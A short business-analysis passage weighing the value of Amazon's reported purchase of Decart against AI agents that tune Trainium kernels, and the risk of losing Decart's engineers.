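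AI could do much of that automation, but it could also make Decart's skills less scarce. Amazon already offers agents that write and tune kernels for Trainium. If such agents could match Decart's 25% gain after one year, Amazon would have bought only a one-year lead. On a million chips, that lead would be worth about $2.3 billion, less than a third of the price. On five million, it would be worth $11.5 billion, so even a short lead could pay off if Amazon applied Decart's optimizations widely and quickly.

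Decart's engineers might also get more out of those agents than others can. They know which measurements reveal a bottleneck and can tell when a faster kernel has made the output worse, so it is important for Amazon to keep them. The reported terms give the founders a strong reason to stay, but the engineers below them probably have much of the detailed knowledge of kernels, and other chip companies and AI labs would want to hire them. If several left in the first year, Amazon would still own their code but would have fewer people who could adapt it to Trainium4.
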